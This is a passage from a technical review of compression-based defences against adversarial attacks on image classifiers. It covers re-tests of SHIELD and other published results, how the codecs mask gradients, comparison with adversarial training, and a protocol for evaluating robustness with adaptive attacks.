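The perturbation is four times the 4/255 that Das and colleagues mostly used in the original tests, which accounts for some of the damage. But it is the same in every row, so the fall from 38.1% to 1.7% comes from the attacker's knowledge. Keeping the weights secret helped little, since an attacker who trained four substitutes did almost as much damage as one who had stolen a real network.

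Cornelius and colleagues also trained four networks from scratch on compressed images. The average cosine similarity between the networks' weights fell from 0.64 to 0.42. This greater distance between the weights made the wrong answers harder to control, and the attacker obtained the chosen label on 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%. However, accuracy hardly improved and was still only 2.2%.

The re-test also uncovered a mistake in the original evaluation. SHIELD's code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, and the attacks had not accounted for the crop. Cornelius and colleagues noticed this because their adversarial images fooled their own version of SHIELD but not the published one. When they removed the crop, the images fooled the published version too. They found that cropping had contributed significantly to the reported robustness, so the original figures overstate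 the robustness gained from compression and retraining. Removing the crop probably also explains why clean accuracy was lower in the re-test (63.3%) than in the original (72.1%).

### Combining weak defences

Zhang and Gao combine compression, retraining and several networks, hoping that the combination is stronger than any one part alone. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether this was true of three combined defences. They measured the L2 size of the perturbation an informed attacker needed, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

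Feature squeezing, a defence that resembles compression, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. On MNIST, the average perturbation was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 with one-bit colour and 4.76 with the full combination. Most of the protection therefore came from one-bit colour, which rounds each pixel to black or white, and MNIST digits are already nearly black and white.

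On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation sizes were 0.21 without a defence, 0.95 with three-bit colour and 0.60 with the combination. The combination cannot really be weaker than colour reduction alone, because an image that passes the detector will usually fool the reduced-colour copy too. The search against colour reduction alone was probably worse at finding small perturbations. An attack shows only that a perturbation of a given size is enough, and a better attack may find a smaller one.

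He et al. also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. The perturbation required for a successful attack rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too faint to see. Perturbations computed against one detector often fooled another, in up to 96% of cases for one pair, which helps explain why combining the detectors added so little.

### One approximation for each network

Zhang and Gao argue that five networks with different compression settings are hard to attack because no single smooth function imitates all five transformations. But the attacker does not need a single function. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each network can have its own approximation. Let Cₖ be the compression in front of network k, fₖ the score that the network gives to some class, and Aₖ the derivative of the smooth function that replaces Cₖ. The gradient of the average score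 is then approximately

⅕ Σₖ Aₖᵀ ∇fₖ(Cₖ(x))

Every step takes five forward and five backward passes, so the attack needs five times as much computation as an attack on one network. Cornelius and colleagues averaged 16 combinations of network and quality at each step, and SHIELD's accuracy fell to 1.7%.

A single function may be enough for all five transformations. Compression is supposed to return an image close to its input, so the function that returns its input unchanged approximates each of them. The fit may be poor at low quality, but that mainly means the attack needs more steps.

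Zhang and Gao's 60% accuracy under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In their own test, BPDA cut the accuracy of a single network behind JPEG compression to 1%. A combined attack on the five networks might leave accuracy higher than that, since the networks' gradients partly conflict, but the SHIELD result makes 60% look unlikely. Running the combined attack on 1,000 images would take an afternoon on a single graphics card.

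### Codecs that are harder to attack

Some recent evidence is more favorable to compression, though not to JPEG. *Keep It Real* (August 2025) argues that a codec is hard to attack when its output looks realistic. Realistic here means that the decoded images, taken together, resemble natural photographs, even if the codec has invented some of the detail. The study compares codecs that differ mainly in realism. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of the codec Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

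The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. For JPEG, "gradient through codec" means the gradient through a differentiable approximation of the codec. The imitation network is trained to reproduce the codec's output.

| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | Gradient through codec | Codec treated as unchanged input | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
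| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

JPEG gives almost no protection against the best attack. Hyperprior clearly masks its gradient, since attacks that follow its true gradient fail but attacks that ignore the codec greatly reduce accuracy. As a control, the study replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector. At 16/255 and 400 steps, accuracy was 76.6% with the random vector and 77.8% with the real gradient, so the real gradient held no useful information.

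No approximation was best for every codec. Treating the codec's output as identical to its input worked well on Hyperprior but badly on CRDR, so an evaluator who used only that approximation would have credited CRDR with about 51% accuracy.

The argument for realism relies on CRDR, whose results depend heavily on the length of the attack. Those results are for ε = 4/255 on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
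|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Most of the study's comparisons use a 10-step attack, which makes the realistic version look nearly twice as accurate as it is under the longer attack. The realistic version still does better than the other version under the longer attack. Part of this advantage comes from its higher clean accuracy, but it also keeps a larger share of that accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. The study did not repeat its runs with different random seeds, but a gap of more than 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

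Compressing an image many times seemed to make JPEG a better defense, as Räber and colleagues had reported earlier. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy under PGD was 67.9% when the attacker followed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker used the gradient through one round. An undefended network kept 78.9% accuracy against attack images computed with the gradient through 25 rounds, which shows that the longer gradient was useless for attacks.

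These results support using a realistic codec only as a partial defence at test time, because the study did not retrain the classifiers on the codec's output.

### Perturbing before or after compression

The order of compression and attack also matters. Evans and colleagues found that their FGSM attack did more damage to compressed images than to ordinary ones. When they instead compressed CIFAR-100 images after the attack, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%.

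The restoration is consistent with the older work on cleaning images and has the same limit. The attacker did not account for the compression that followed, so the result does not show what would happen against an attacker who did.

The size of the extra damage from perturbing compressed images is uncertain because the paper's FGSM figures disagree. The text gives 23.4% accuracy at ε = 0.03, while the main table of CIFAR-100 results gives 10.0% at the same ε. Another table, which varies ε, gives 22.8% at 0.04 and 10.0% at 0.06. If 10.0% is the right comparison for the 8.5% accuracy on images compressed beforehand, compressing first lowers accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 15. In the table that varies ε, the gap shrinks from 3.9 points at 0.02 to 0.7 at 0.08, contrary to the claim in the text that it grows.

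Evans and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks on compressed images, and such training could plausibly widen the margins that compression shrinks. An experimenter could check this by repeating their test on networks trained with and without the transformed loss. If the loss widens the margins, perturbing compressed images should do less extra damage to the network trained with it.

### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

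A defence that withstands a careful attack still has to be compared with adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a search for the nearest class boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients.

Evans and colleagues quote the leaderboard's figures for five leading CIFAR-100 models at ε = 8/255.

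| Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DMAT | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| MeanSparse | 75.1% | 42.3% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| DKLDL | 73.9% | 39.2% |
| FDA | 63.6% | 34.6% |

They also attacked these models with PGD on images they had compressed first. Accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower than under PGD on ordinary images. Adversarial training therefore does not remove the problem, although some of the drop may come from the compression itself.

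*Keep It Real* tested the eleven leading RobustBench ImageNet models with public weights. Their clean accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 81.5%, and their accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 ranged from 58.0% to 70.7%. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so the leaderboard's figures may be lower. Zhang and Gao's best result at the same ε was about 31%, with a clean accuracy of 63%. Part of the difference is because the leading models are much larger than a 50-layer ResNet, so a fair test would use the same network for adversarial training and the combined loss.

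Adding CRDR in front of the eleven adversarially trained models lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255. The study suggests that the codec discards features these models use, or that the models are fitted to the exact kind of noise used in their training.

Comparing the two kinds of defence also requires attacks of the same quality. *Keep It Real* reports 35.9% accuracy for CRDR under ten steps of PGD, slightly above the 33.2% for an adversarially trained network by Engstrom and colleagues. With 100 steps or more, CRDR's accuracy falls to about 20%. Adversarially trained networks usually lose far less accuracy under longer attacks, because their gradients are informative from the start.

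### A test protocol

The procedure below tests whether the transformed loss makes a network harder to fool. It is written for a single network on ImageNet, with changes for an ensemble given where needed.

1. For each of five random seeds, fine-tune one network with the transformed loss and one without it (ξ = 1), using the same number of updates. Train a further network adversarially as a reference.
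2. Choose 1,000 test images in advance. Test both networks on them with and without compression of the input, which gives four results per seed.
3. Check that the attack code and the finished system give the same labels on clean images. Save the attacked images with whole-number pixel values and classify the saved files with the finished system. This check would have caught SHIELD's cropping error.
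4. Run AutoAttack on every version. With compression in place, give it an approximate gradient, because otherwise only its random search can work properly.
5. Write an adaptive attack on the whole pipeline. Run the real compression forwards and try at least two approximations backwards. For an ensemble, use one approximation per network and average the scores. Add random starts, and keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
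6. Compute perturbations on the network trained without the transformed loss and apply them to the other one. Include an attack that needs no gradients.
7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack at that ε.
8. Repeat at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 brightness levels. At 128 the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy has to be close to zero.

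AutoAttack cannot replace the adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had included some adaptive test. AutoAttack's designers had tried it on four of these defences, and on two it succeeded only partly, while the hand-built attack succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible and using BPDA only when a plain differentiable version of the defence does not work, because each extra component can introduce an error.

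The amount of computation is manageable. A 100-step attack on 1,000 images at eight values of ε, for 20 combinations of network and input, takes 16 million gradient computations, about as many as 12 or 13 epochs of ordinary ImageNet training. Extra approximations and random starts multiply that number, so it makes sense to try them on 100 images first and keep the ones that produce the strongest attacks.

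For each seed, testing both networks on the same images measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing them on separate samples. If exactly one network is right on 10% of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, compared with about 2 points for separate samples of that size at 40% accuracy. The spread of the differences across the five seeds then shows how much the result depends on the training run.

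### Results that would show masking

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and two more come from the codec experiments. If any of them appears, the evaluator should improve the attack before trusting the accuracy.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A transferred or gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well |
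| Random sampling finds errors that PGD misses | The gradient is leading the search away from them |
| Accuracy stops falling as ε grows | Every smaller perturbation is still available at a larger ε |
| Accuracy stays well above zero at ε = 128/255 | The attacker can erase the whole image |
| A random vector works as well as the gradient | The gradient contains no useful information |
| Another approximation lowers accuracy sharply | The earlier attack was following a poor gradient |

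Passing these checks does not prove that a network is robust. Under 10 steps of PGD, the accuracy of the realistic CRDR codec fell steadily as ε grew, from 46% at 2/255 to 14% at 16/255, as it would in a sound evaluation. But a longer attack cut the accuracy at 4/255 almost in half.

For the combined loss, the most informative check is how the accuracy gap between the two networks changes as the attack improves. If the network trained with the transformed loss leads by 6 points under 10 steps of PGD but only 1 point under 200, most of the original lead came from gradients that were harder to follow. If the lead stays near 6 points under longer attacks, other approximations and gradient-free search, the loss has probably made the network itself more stable.
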